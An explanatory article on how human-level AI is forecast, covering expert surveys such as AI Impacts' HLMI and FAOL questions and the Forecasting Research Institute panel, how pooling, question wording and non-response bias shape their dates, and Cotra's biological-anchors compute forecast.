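# Forecasting human-level AI from expert opinion and observed progress, and where the 2022 Gato debate fits

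## What exactly do these forecasts predict?

A forecast of human-level AI is an estimate of when machines will be able to do what people can do. Researchers can ask experts, mostly people who publish in machine learning, for dates and probabilities. They can also measure past progress, in computing hardware or in how well machines do on set tasks, and extend it to a chosen threshold. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) treats measured trends as objective evidence and expert predictions as a crucial addition. Both methods have a weakness, since someone who is good at building AI may not be good at forecasting it, and a trend gives a date only after someone decides what level of computing power or test performance counts as human-level.

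Three very different forecasts of human-level AI appeared in the spring and summer of 2022. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had just presented Gato, a single system that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. In The Next Web's *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI* (2022), published on 13 May, a journalist took Gato as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "won't be happening in our lifetimes". Nando de Freitas, a lead researcher at DeepMind, replied on Twitter the next day: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The Next Web printed his thread in full in *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI*. Between 12 June and 3 August, 738 machine-learning researchers answered AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Their pooled answers gave even odds that machines would beat people at every task by 2059,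 which the survey team later recalculated as 2060.

These answers conflict less than they seem to. De Freitas made a claim about how to reach AGI but gave no date, so a person could accept his claim and still expect AGI to take until 2059. The journalist gave no probability, but he does disagree with the survey, since many people alive in 2022 can expect to live until 2059. Comparing the answers further requires knowing what each of them was referring to.

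Scaling means improving a model by enlarging it, its data and its training compute, with little change of method. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A token is a small chunk of data, such as a piece of a word. A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens and draws on the others when processing each one. De Freitas's own list was somewhat wider, also including smarter memory and more kinds of input, but he described everything on it as a scaling challenge and held that solving these challenges "is what will deliver AGI".

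### The definitions, from easier to harder

Human-level AI is too loose an idea to forecast because it doesn't specify which humans the AI must match, at what work, or at what price. Each forecast therefore predicts something narrower. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, though writers differ. Two definitions from the press give a forecaster little to check. The Next Web's journalist meant an AI that could do and learn anything a human could, given the same access. Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* described it as AI with the "flexibility and resourcefulness of human intelligence".

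Grace and colleagues wanted to capture what people mean by "human-level AI", so they took a definition from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom and made it more demanding. They called the result high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also asked some respondents about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2022 and 2023 surveys kept both questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which collected 2,778 responses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a strict definition of AGI. It surveys a standing panel of AI experts, the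 general public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record on forecasting questions.

| Definition | Work the machines must be able to do | Standard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey | Most human professions | At least as good as a typical human | No condition |
| AGI in the usual sense | Most or all cognitive tasks | As good as people | No condition |
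| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | At most five times that of human labour |
| FAOL, AI Impacts surveys | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Lower than human workers |
| HLMI, AI Impacts surveys | Every task | Better than human workers | Lower than human workers |

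The order of the first two rows is debatable, because "most professions" includes some manual work and "cognitive tasks" does not. The third and fourth rows differ greatly. A system that never touches a physical object could satisfy the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, while FAOL and HLMI also cover the work of surgeons and electricians.

The last two rows describe nearly the same thing. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, it is hard to see which occupation would be left, so on paper HLMI is at least as hard to reach as FAOL. Yet survey respondents have put FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI each time, so they can hardly have read the definitions that way.

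Small changes of wording also make it risky to treat one survey as confirmation of another. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of researchers that, like the 2022 survey, gave even odds of HLMI by about 2060. But the 2019 survey reworded the definition of HLMI, and AI Impacts warns that much of that survey's data is not directly comparable with its own, so the matching dates support each other less than they appear to.

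### Feasible, provided that science carries on

The HLMI question includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". A truck driver's job therefore counts as automatable once somebody could build a machine that drives better and more cheaply than a person, even if haulage firms take another twenty years to buy the machines or a government forbids them. For the survey's narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, Grace and colleagues define a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it in less than a year if it chose to. Respondents are also told to ignore work where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. HLMI could therefore arrive in a year when unemployment barely changes. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires the system to be commercially available, but not widely bought.

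The HLMI question has a further condition. Respondents are to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The wording leaves open what would count. A world war presumably would, and it is less clear whether a long legal ban on large training runs would. Either way, the published date is a conditional one, and a reader who wants an unconditional forecast has to supply a probability of disruption:

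P(HLMI by 2047) = P(no disruption) × P(HLMI by 2047, given no disruption) + P(disruption) × P(HLMI by 2047, given disruption)

The 2023 survey puts the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 50% if there is no disruption. If we assume a 20% chance of disruption, and a 10% chance of HLMI by 2047 in that case, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%. The correction is modest with these invented numbers, but it would grow for later dates because there is more time for a disruption to occur. The FAOL questions don't have this condition, which is another reason not to compare the two dates directly.

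### A forecast is a curve

A complete forecast gives, for every year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. Statisticians call this a cumulative distribution function. The probability can rise or stay flat over time but never fall. If it levels off below 100%, the remainder is the chance that the event never happens.

The surveys ask for three points on this curve because few people could draw the whole of it. In 2023, half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Using the raw answers, Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the first group's median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years. These correspond to a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2073.

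Across both groups, the pooled forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Adamczewski reads the same curve as giving 20% by 2031 and 80% by 2110, which leaves a one in five chance that HLMI takes longer. People tend to quote only 2047, as the year in which researchers "expect" HLMI, but that date doesn't show how widely the probability is spread. A forecast with nearly all its probability between 2045 and 2049 could have the same median.

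The early end of the curve is also easy to misread. If 2027 ends without HLMI, that would not show that the forecast was wrong, because it gave HLMI only a 10% chance of arriving by then. The 10% and 50% years can also move in opposite directions. Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the 50% year moved earlier, from 2061 to 2047, while the 10% year moved later, from 2025 to 2027. Anyone who followed only the median would miss the second change. Adamczewski advises quoting at least two points on the curve or, where there is room for only one phrase, giving a range of years instead of the median.

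Some respondents to the 2023 survey answered "never" or "infinity" when asked for a number of years, and the analysts recorded these answers as 100,000,000. A handful of such answers can badly distort a simple average. The mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI is about 457,000 years, while the median is 50. The survey team avoided this by averaging probabilities instead of years. But they first fitted each person's three answers with a gamma distribution, a standard two-parameter curve that always rises to 100% eventually. The curve can therefore only represent a respondent who thinks HLMI may be impossible as someone who expects a very long wait.

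The Forecasting Research Institute handled this better, by asking two questions. Its experts first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists; the median answer was 80%. Then they gave dates on the assumption that this happens: 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065. A hasty reader will take away "2050". Multiplying through by the 80% gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds somewhere between the last two dates. (Only roughly, since multiplying one median answer by another isn't strictly valid.)

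### Whose median?

"The median" can also mean two things in this literature. Sometimes it is the median respondent's answer, the middle one when all the answers to a question are put in order. Other times it is the median of a pooled distribution. To find that, an analyst averages everyone's probability curves year by year into a single curve and finds the year in which it crosses 50%.

Suppose three researchers give HLMI probabilities of 60%, 6% and 0% for 2035, and of 99%, 90% and 30% for 2070. The medians are 6% and 90%, while the averages are 22% and 73%. The most confident researcher raises the average for 2035 and the most doubtful one lowers it for 2070, so averaging gives a flatter forecast curve than taking the median. Adamczewski found this pattern in the 2023 data for HLMI, FAOL and all four individual occupations in the survey. He prefers the median but has very low confidence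 that it is an improvement, and nobody seems to have a decisive argument for either method.

The AI Impacts dates, including 2027 and 2047, come from pooled averages, so it is wrong to say that the typical AI researcher in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's 80% and 2050 do describe a median respondent. Its 2050 date is for non-physical work and assumes that AGI comes before 2100, while the 2023 survey's 2047 date is for every task, so the closeness of the two dates doesn't mean that the two groups nearly agree.

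A pooled curve also looks much the same whether every researcher is deeply unsure or each is quite sure of a different decade. The 2023 survey showed a good deal of this second kind of disagreement. Adamczewski combined the task and occupation questions and used curves fitted to each person's answers to estimate their probability of full automation by 2048. It was below 1% for a quarter of the respondents and above 60% for another quarter.

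## What do surveys of AI researchers predict, and how much depends on the question?

Donald Michie, a British computer scientist, published a poll of his colleagues on human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 1973, and researchers have run many more since. The longest-running series belongs to AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it asked machine-learning researchers for dates, using nearly the same words each time. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an older survey still often quoted beside the series, found that the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

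| Survey | Asked in | Respondents | Forecast of | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | AI experts | HLMI, in the older and easier definition | 2040–2050 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 352 authors from two publication venues | HLMI | 2061 |
| Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues | 2019 | AI and machine-learning researchers | HLMI, reworded | 2060 |
| AI Impacts | June–August 2022 | 738 authors from two venues (about 17% of those invited) | HLMI | 2060 |
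| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues (15%) | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 authors from six venues (10% replied) | HLMI | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Standing panel of AI experts | AGI, for non-physical work | 2050, if most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists |

The 2022 survey's pooled date moved from 2059 to 2060, though no respondent had changed an answer. Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote that the shift came from small changes to their code and better data cleaning, both done before they compared the result with the 2023 survey.

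The December 2024 survey came out only in September 2026, when its answers were more than 18 months old. The Hungarian financial news site Portfolio gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes this as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. It can't be the largest by number of respondents, since 2,778 people had taken part the year before.

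Only the four surveys that Grace's team ran can show a change over time, because the others used different definitions and different groups of people. Across those four, the date by which researchers gave even odds of human-level AI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, another thirteen years earlier by 2023, and another five by the end of 2024. That date was 45 years away in the 2016 survey and 18 years away in the 2024 survey.

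AI Impacts surveyed a wider sample in 2023, but this probably doesn't explain the thirteen-year move. In 2022 it invited authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added a third (ICLR), two conferences with a wider range of AI topics (AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). According to Grace and colleagues, people from the new and old venues held similar opinions. Chance doesn't explain the move well either, since a significance test on the respondents who had answered in years gave a p-value of .0001.

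Their answers about particular tasks changed much less. Both surveys asked about the same 32 tasks, including folding laundry, transcribing speech and writing a high-school history essay. On average, the date by which respondents gave these tasks a 50% chance moved one year earlier, though for 11 of the 32 it moved later. Over the same period, the 50% date for FAOL, the automation of every occupation, moved 48 years earlier. One possible explanation is that researchers have some evidence for estimating when laundry folding will be automated but very little for estimating when every occupation will be, so a year of striking news changes the second estimate far more.

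### From three answers to one year

AI Impacts gets from a few thousand questionnaires to a single year in four steps. Each respondent first supplies three points, and the analysts next fit a gamma distribution to them, which fills in the years between and beyond. Its cumulative form is

F(t) = (1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

where t is the number of years from the survey and Γ is the gamma function, which here only makes sure that the curve tops out at 100%. The analysts can adjust two numbers: k sets the shape of the curve, for instance whether it rises at once or stays low for a while first, and θ stretches it over a longer or shorter period. They pick the k and θ that bring the curve close to the three points. Since there are three points and only two adjustable numbers, the curve will usually miss some of them slightly.

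The third step is to average everybody's curves year by year:

F_pooled(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The analysts then read off the year in which the pooled curve reaches 50%.

Ana and Ben are two invented respondents. Ana gives 1.5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 10 years for 50% and 33 years for 90%. Ben gives 15, 100 and 332 years. Both sets of answers fit the simplest gamma curve, with k = 1, for which the formula reduces to F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the person's median.

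| Years from now | Ana | Ben | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 7% | 28% |
| 26 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 55 | 98% | 32% | 65% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 50% | 75% |

The pooled median is 26 years. The average of the two personal medians is 55 years, by which time the pooled curve has reached 65%. The pooled median is lower because Ana's curve has nearly finished rising by 26 years, and Ben's slower curve has risen a little too.

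The method also limits the influence of extreme answers. If Ben changes his median from 100 years to 1,000, the average of the medians rises from 55 to 505 years, but the pooled median rises only from 26 to 49. The drawback is that the published date may match hardly anyone's own forecast. Ana thinks HLMI will very probably arrive by year 26 and Ben thinks it very probably won't, so the headline "Researchers expect HLMI in 26 years" would describe neither of them.

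Pooling doesn't always give an earlier date than the median answer. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues report median answers for FAOL of 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. The median year for a 50% chance was therefore 2116, while the pooled result was 2136. Part of that difference presumably comes from the respondents who answered the question in its other format, which tends to produce later dates.

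The shaded band in published graphs of the pooled curve is a confidence interval, which shows how precisely the sample estimates the average view, not how widely opinions range. It was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people had answered. Grace and colleagues note that the respondents' views had not converged.

### Filling in the year or filling in the probability

AI Impacts asks some respondents for a number of years (the "fixed-probabilities" format) and others for a probability (the "fixed-years" format). It randomly assigns each person to one format for the whole questionnaire, so the two groups should hold the same opinions on average.

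In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, while the fixed-years group gave it the same chance by 2057. Both groups saw the same definition of HLMI, and the fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues say they do not know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The familiar date of 2047 combines both formats, and a team that had used only one would have reported 2040 or 2057 from the same sample.

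This effect is larger than the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but it doesn't explain that change, since both surveys used both formats and the effect should be present in each. Even the later of the two 2023 answers was 34 years, compared with 37 years for the two formats combined in 2022. The effect does make it hard to compare these surveys with any that used a single format. A ten-year difference between two such surveys could easily come from the question format.

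Respondents to the 2023 survey also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, which let the analysts project a date without asking for one. If someone started five years ago and thinks the area has covered a quarter of the distance, the rest would take fifteen more years at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI when asked directly.

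The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both numbers came from the same population, and a projection for one area is weak evidence of when machines will do every task. The calculation also assumes that progress has a constant speed. Of those asked, 60% thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area and 17% in the first half, so a projection that allowed for acceleration would presumably give an earlier date.

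The Forecasting Research Institute had a different problem with wording. On some questions, members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) predict what the panel itself will later say. For one, they were given several scenarios for 2030 and predicted what share of panelists would pick each as closest to the truth. The average expert expected 23% to pick the "rapid" one. The institute's report at first gave this figure as a plain probability. The institute reworded it after criticism from a blogger called titotal, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

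The two statements can differ widely. An expert who is certain that a fifth of the panel will call 2030 "rapid", and that this fifth will be wrong, should answer 20% while giving rapid progress no chance. For the institute's AGI question, experts do give a probability, but it is still the probability that most panelists will agree that AGI exists. An expert who thinks the panel will be slow to recognise AGI should therefore give a later date than the one when they expect AGI to arrive.

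### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The largest effect of wording in these surveys is the gap between HLMI, which is about tasks, and FAOL, which is about occupations.

| Asked in | HLMI, even odds | FAOL, even odds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The answers are hard to reconcile, since machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Combining separate tasks into whole jobs might explain a gap of a few years, but nobody has proposed that it would take until the next century. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap, though they list several possibilities across the preprint and the journal version.

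One possible explanation for the gap is that only the HLMI question rules out a major disruption to science, so respondents who expect a war or a collapse of research funding should give a later date for FAOL. The published figures allow a rough test. The 2023 respondents gave FAOL a 10% chance of arriving by 2037, while their pooled forecast for HLMI reached 20% by 2031. Suppose the two questions describe the same event and differ only in this condition. The risk of disruption could then lower the chance from at least 20% to 10% only if respondents thought a major disruption to science before 2037 was at least as likely as not. Few respondents can have believed that, so the condition probably explains only a small part of the gap.

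Respondents might also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" and only of mental work when they read "tasks". Grace and colleagues mention this possibility because of what they heard while testing the questions on volunteers. Two other survey results count against it as the main explanation. Respondents gave a 50% chance that a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years, so they can't have expected manual skill to prevent automation until 2116. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they gave answers that fell most often into computer and mathematical work (91), followed by the sciences (77). Healthcare, where manual skill matters more, came third with 56.

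The same tests suggested that some people read FAOL as a question about adoption, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. "Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which machines have taken the jobs, and customers, unions and legislators could delay that for decades after the technology exists. This reading could explain a large gap, though the survey has no direct evidence of how many people shared it.

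The order of the questions may also matter. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automatable, then name one of the last occupations they expected to be automated and estimate its date. Someone who has just predicted 2110 for the hardest job they can think of can't consistently say that all jobs will be automatable by 2050. The HLMI question has no such lead-in, and respondents who read "every task" may think of the tasks that machines already do fairly well.

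If that is right, people who quote only the HLMI date are leaving out the FAOL date, which respondents thought about more. The survey contains some evidence for this. Respondents gave even odds of AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. That is three years after the date they gave for machines beating people at every task. This evidence is weak because different people answered the two questions, and a problem that no human has solved may not count as a task for human workers.

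The earlier HLMI date also has some support. The 19-year projection from people's own areas of research is close to it and far from the 93 years that the same survey gave for FAOL. Thinking through examples can also mislead as well as help, if respondents picture today's methods trying to do each job and struggle to imagine the methods of 2070. Asking about occupations first and then about HLMI would test the order effect. Without such a test, a reader who wants one date from the 2023 survey has to choose between 2047 (HLMI) and 2116 (FAOL) or combine them somehow. That choice changes the date by more than the HLMI forecast has moved since 2016.

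### Who gets asked

Wording changes the answers even within one sample, and surveys of different people vary further. Recent results are far apart. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by Cybernews in October 2026. Of those polled, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. The median respondent therefore expected AGI within about five years. A few months earlier, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had said 2050, assuming that AGI comes this century.

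Part of this difference again comes from definitions. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. That is much easier to meet than a standard of beating the 90th-percentile professional at nearly everything in every desk job. But definitions can't explain why the Forecasting Research Institute's date is later than the AI Impacts survey's 2042, since the AI Impacts survey covers physical work too. The two asked different people at different times, and one reports a pooled curve while the other reports a median respondent. The published results don't separate the effects of these differences. The Cybernews poll also deserves less weight than either, because it had only 103 respondents and was open to anyone who had contributed to a preprint.

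A survey can choose respondents for their interest in AGI or their general standing in machine learning. People who specialise in AGI have thought more about the question, but many chose the field because they already believed that AGI was achievable within a career, so their optimism came before their expertise. AI Impacts avoids this by inviting everyone it can reach who published at the chosen venues, whatever their subject. Most of them work on narrower problems, and the survey relies on them having a sense of how fast the field moves. This doesn't remove selection altogether. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that such samples may still over-represent people who are optimistic about AI's potential, since pessimists are less likely to enter the field.

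Selecting respondents by publication may now also bias the survey toward later dates. Companies that build the most advanced systems publish less at academic venues than they used to, and Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts team thinks their staff are probably under-represented in the 2024 sample. If these researchers share their employers' expectations, including them would make the forecast dates earlier, because the median expert on the LEAP panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do. It is harder to say whether the dates would be more accurate. These researchers know more because they can see unreleased systems, but they also have a financial and reputational stake in fast progress.

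According to Portfolio, the general public expected slower progress than the experts in 71% of LEAP's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037. The superforecasters, who were recruited for their forecasting record and not for any knowledge of AI, said 2028, so superior forecasting skill doesn't explain the experts' caution on this question.

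### Who answers

Most researchers ignore AI Impacts' survey invitations. Commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary posted for general readers, lilly objected that a 15% response rate left a lot of room for bias. The commenter argued that many AI researchers don't seem very worried about the risks of AI, so they may not have opened the survey, and they would have answered differently. This objection is about the risk questions, but it also applies to the predicted dates. People who have no patience for talk of human-level AI may well put it far in the future, and they have less reason to spend fifteen minutes on a questionnaire about it.

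Grace answered this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. On the response rate, she cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median rate of 26%, in which surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect only about 10%. Another recent survey of AI researchers, similar in size and recruitment, got 4%. These comparisons show that 15% is respectable for a survey of its kind, but they don't answer the objection that the people who replied may not resemble those who didn't.

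Grace's other replies come closer to addressing the concern that respondents selected themselves. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so people could not easily decide whether to take part based on their views about risk. The team wrote to each author individually, sent several reminders and paid respondents, typically $50, to attract people with no special interest. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, so very few of them can have quit because the questions annoyed them. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any. In 2022 Grace also tried different logos and affiliations on the invitations, some connected with AI safety, and saw no systematic difference in response rates, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

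Grace grants that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, but argues that there are too few of them to matter much. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. Among respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is good evidence about the risk answers. The FAQ has no matching check for the HLMI date, but because the pooled forecast averages respondents' curves, we can estimate how far such people could move it. If the 10.3% with a particular interest gave HLMI an average chance of 80% by 2047, everyone else must have averaged about 47% for the pooled figure to be 50%, so removing the interested group would lower it by only three points.

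The team also looked up the backgrounds of many people who hadn't replied. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else did. This makes the published date slightly too late. The error must be small, because even if nearly everyone invited had studied in Asia, the correction would be at most 0.16 × 11, or a little under two years. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate, but they made up only about a tenth of the population, and the difference in their answers was about how extreme the outcomes of AI would be.

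None of these checks measures the opinions of the 85% who did not reply in 2023, beyond what their backgrounds suggest. If they would have given HLMI an average chance of 40% by 2047 instead of 50%, the figure for all invited researchers would be 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 40%, or 41.5%. A fairly modest difference of opinion among non-respondents would therefore change the result more than removing all the enthusiasts. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they were declining. Only twelve used it, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent what they thought the research would lead to, such as calls to slow AI down. Grace suggests paying some invitees much more than $50 and seeing whether the additional respondents answer differently. That would be a better test than the existing checks because it would reach some people who currently don't respond.

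There is little sign that non-response has distorted the predicted dates by decades, though that possibility hasn't been ruled out. By contrast, AI Impacts has repeatedly measured the effects of question wording by randomly assigning respondents to different versions, and those effects are large.

### What the answers are good for

Grace calls the dates rough estimates and points out that researchers disagree so widely that most of them must be far off, though this leaves open whether the group does better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* observes that an expert's record of predicting AGI can't be checked, because AGI arrives only once. Narrower milestones, such as the 32 tasks, do allow some checking. Grace still defends collecting the dates, because governments and companies have to act on some guess about the future of AI, and guesses from many fairly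 well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

The surveys are much more reliable as a record of what researchers believe. Grace gives the example of the once-common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about it causing human extinction. A survey can refute that claim without anyone knowing the true risk. In the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, so experts do not agree that the risk of such an outcome is negligible.

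AI researchers disagree about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, and they seem to underestimate how much. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said not much, 46% said a moderate amount and only 10% said a lot. Adamczewski found that answers in the same survey varied widely, so many of these people must disagree with their colleagues more than they think. Experts also disagree about single, well-defined achievements. In a 2025 LEAP survey, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%.

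Repeating a survey with the same wording also shows how opinion changes. The HLMI date may be wrong by decades in either direction, but the wording should bias the answers in a similar way each time, so a move from 2060 to 2047 in fifteen months is good evidence that researchers changed their minds because something about AI in that period surprised them. The change alone doesn't show that the earlier date is more accurate, because researchers can overreact to news like anyone else.

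The 2023 survey also asked researchers what has driven AI progress so far, which is closer to their own experience than the arrival of HLMI. They estimated how much less progress there would have been over the past decade if only half as much of one input had been available. The inputs were researchers' effort, funding, training data, better algorithms and the fall in the cost of computing. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have hurt progress most, and that halving researchers' effort or the improvement in algorithms would have hurt it least. The differences were not large, and Grace and colleagues take the fairly even answers as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause. They also suspect that some people misunderstood the question, because an unexpected number answered that all or none of the progress would have been lost.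 These answers give some support, but not much, to forecasting AI from the growth of computing power.

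## Can the growth of computing power give a date?

One way to forecast human-level AI without polling anyone is to estimate how much computation it needs and when that much will become affordable. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a human brain performs each second and expected supercomputers to match it by about 2010. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later brought similar forecasts to a wider audience. Supercomputers did become that fast, but nobody knew what program to run on them. Training a neural network is one way to find such a program, but it takes far more computation than running the trained network for a few seconds.

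In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, therefore estimated training compute instead. Her draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, estimated when an AI project could first afford to train a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined this "transformative AI" more precisely as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Cotra considers this easier to reach than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because machines that only complement human workers could achieve it.

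### What would the training cost?

Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and took the computation that "trained" it as a guide. She counted that computation in six ways, which she called anchors. *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, lists all six.

The lifetime anchor counts the computation that one brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor counts all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Cotra estimated this by assuming that about 10²¹ ancestral creatures were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

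Three more anchors assume a neural network that does about as much processing per second as a brain. Its training compute is then

FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per data point × number of data points

A "second of experience" is as much data as a person takes in during a second, however fast the machine runs. The number of data points comes from scaling laws, the measured relationships between a network's size, its training data and its performance. The middle term, the effective horizon length, is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. It's about one second for predicting the next word of a text, and could be months for running a business. Cotra considered values from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years). She called the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty, since making it a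 thousand times longer means training takes a thousand times as much computation.

The genome anchor assumes the same processing speed but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

| Anchor | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, with a short, medium or long horizon | 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP | 15%, 30% and 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
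| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| None (all six are far too low) | – | 10% |

The medians span 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and each anchor also has a wide range. The weights are Cotra's judgement of how plausible each anchor is.

### From a threshold to a year

These figures assume the algorithms of 2020, and Cotra projected three trends that would make such training affordable. She estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years. Every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the compute needed. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, and that cost would then double every 2.5 years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's annual output.

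Forecasters combine such trends into effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. When three quantities each double every 2.5 years, effective compute grows by a factor of 2^(3/2.5), or about 2.3, each year. The probability for any year is the share of Cotra's weighted distribution that lies below the effective compute a project could afford that year. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

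She thought the curve was too optimistic for the first few years, because data, testing or regulation could delay a project that could afford the compute. She thought it was too pessimistic beyond about fifty years, because researchers would probably have found another route by then. Her date also assumes that nothing halts AI research, much as the surveys' HLMI date does.

The forecast depends heavily on the affordability trends. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute kept Cotra's anchors but replaced some of her other inputs with superforecasters' predictions from a 2022 tournament. This lowered the chance that the compute would be affordable by 2050 from about 46% to about 20%. The superforecasters had expected the most expensive training run to cost about $35 million by 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million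 to train, so Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was closer.

### Why Cotra moved her date to 2040

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median from 2050 to 2040. She raised her probability by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and gave 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050.

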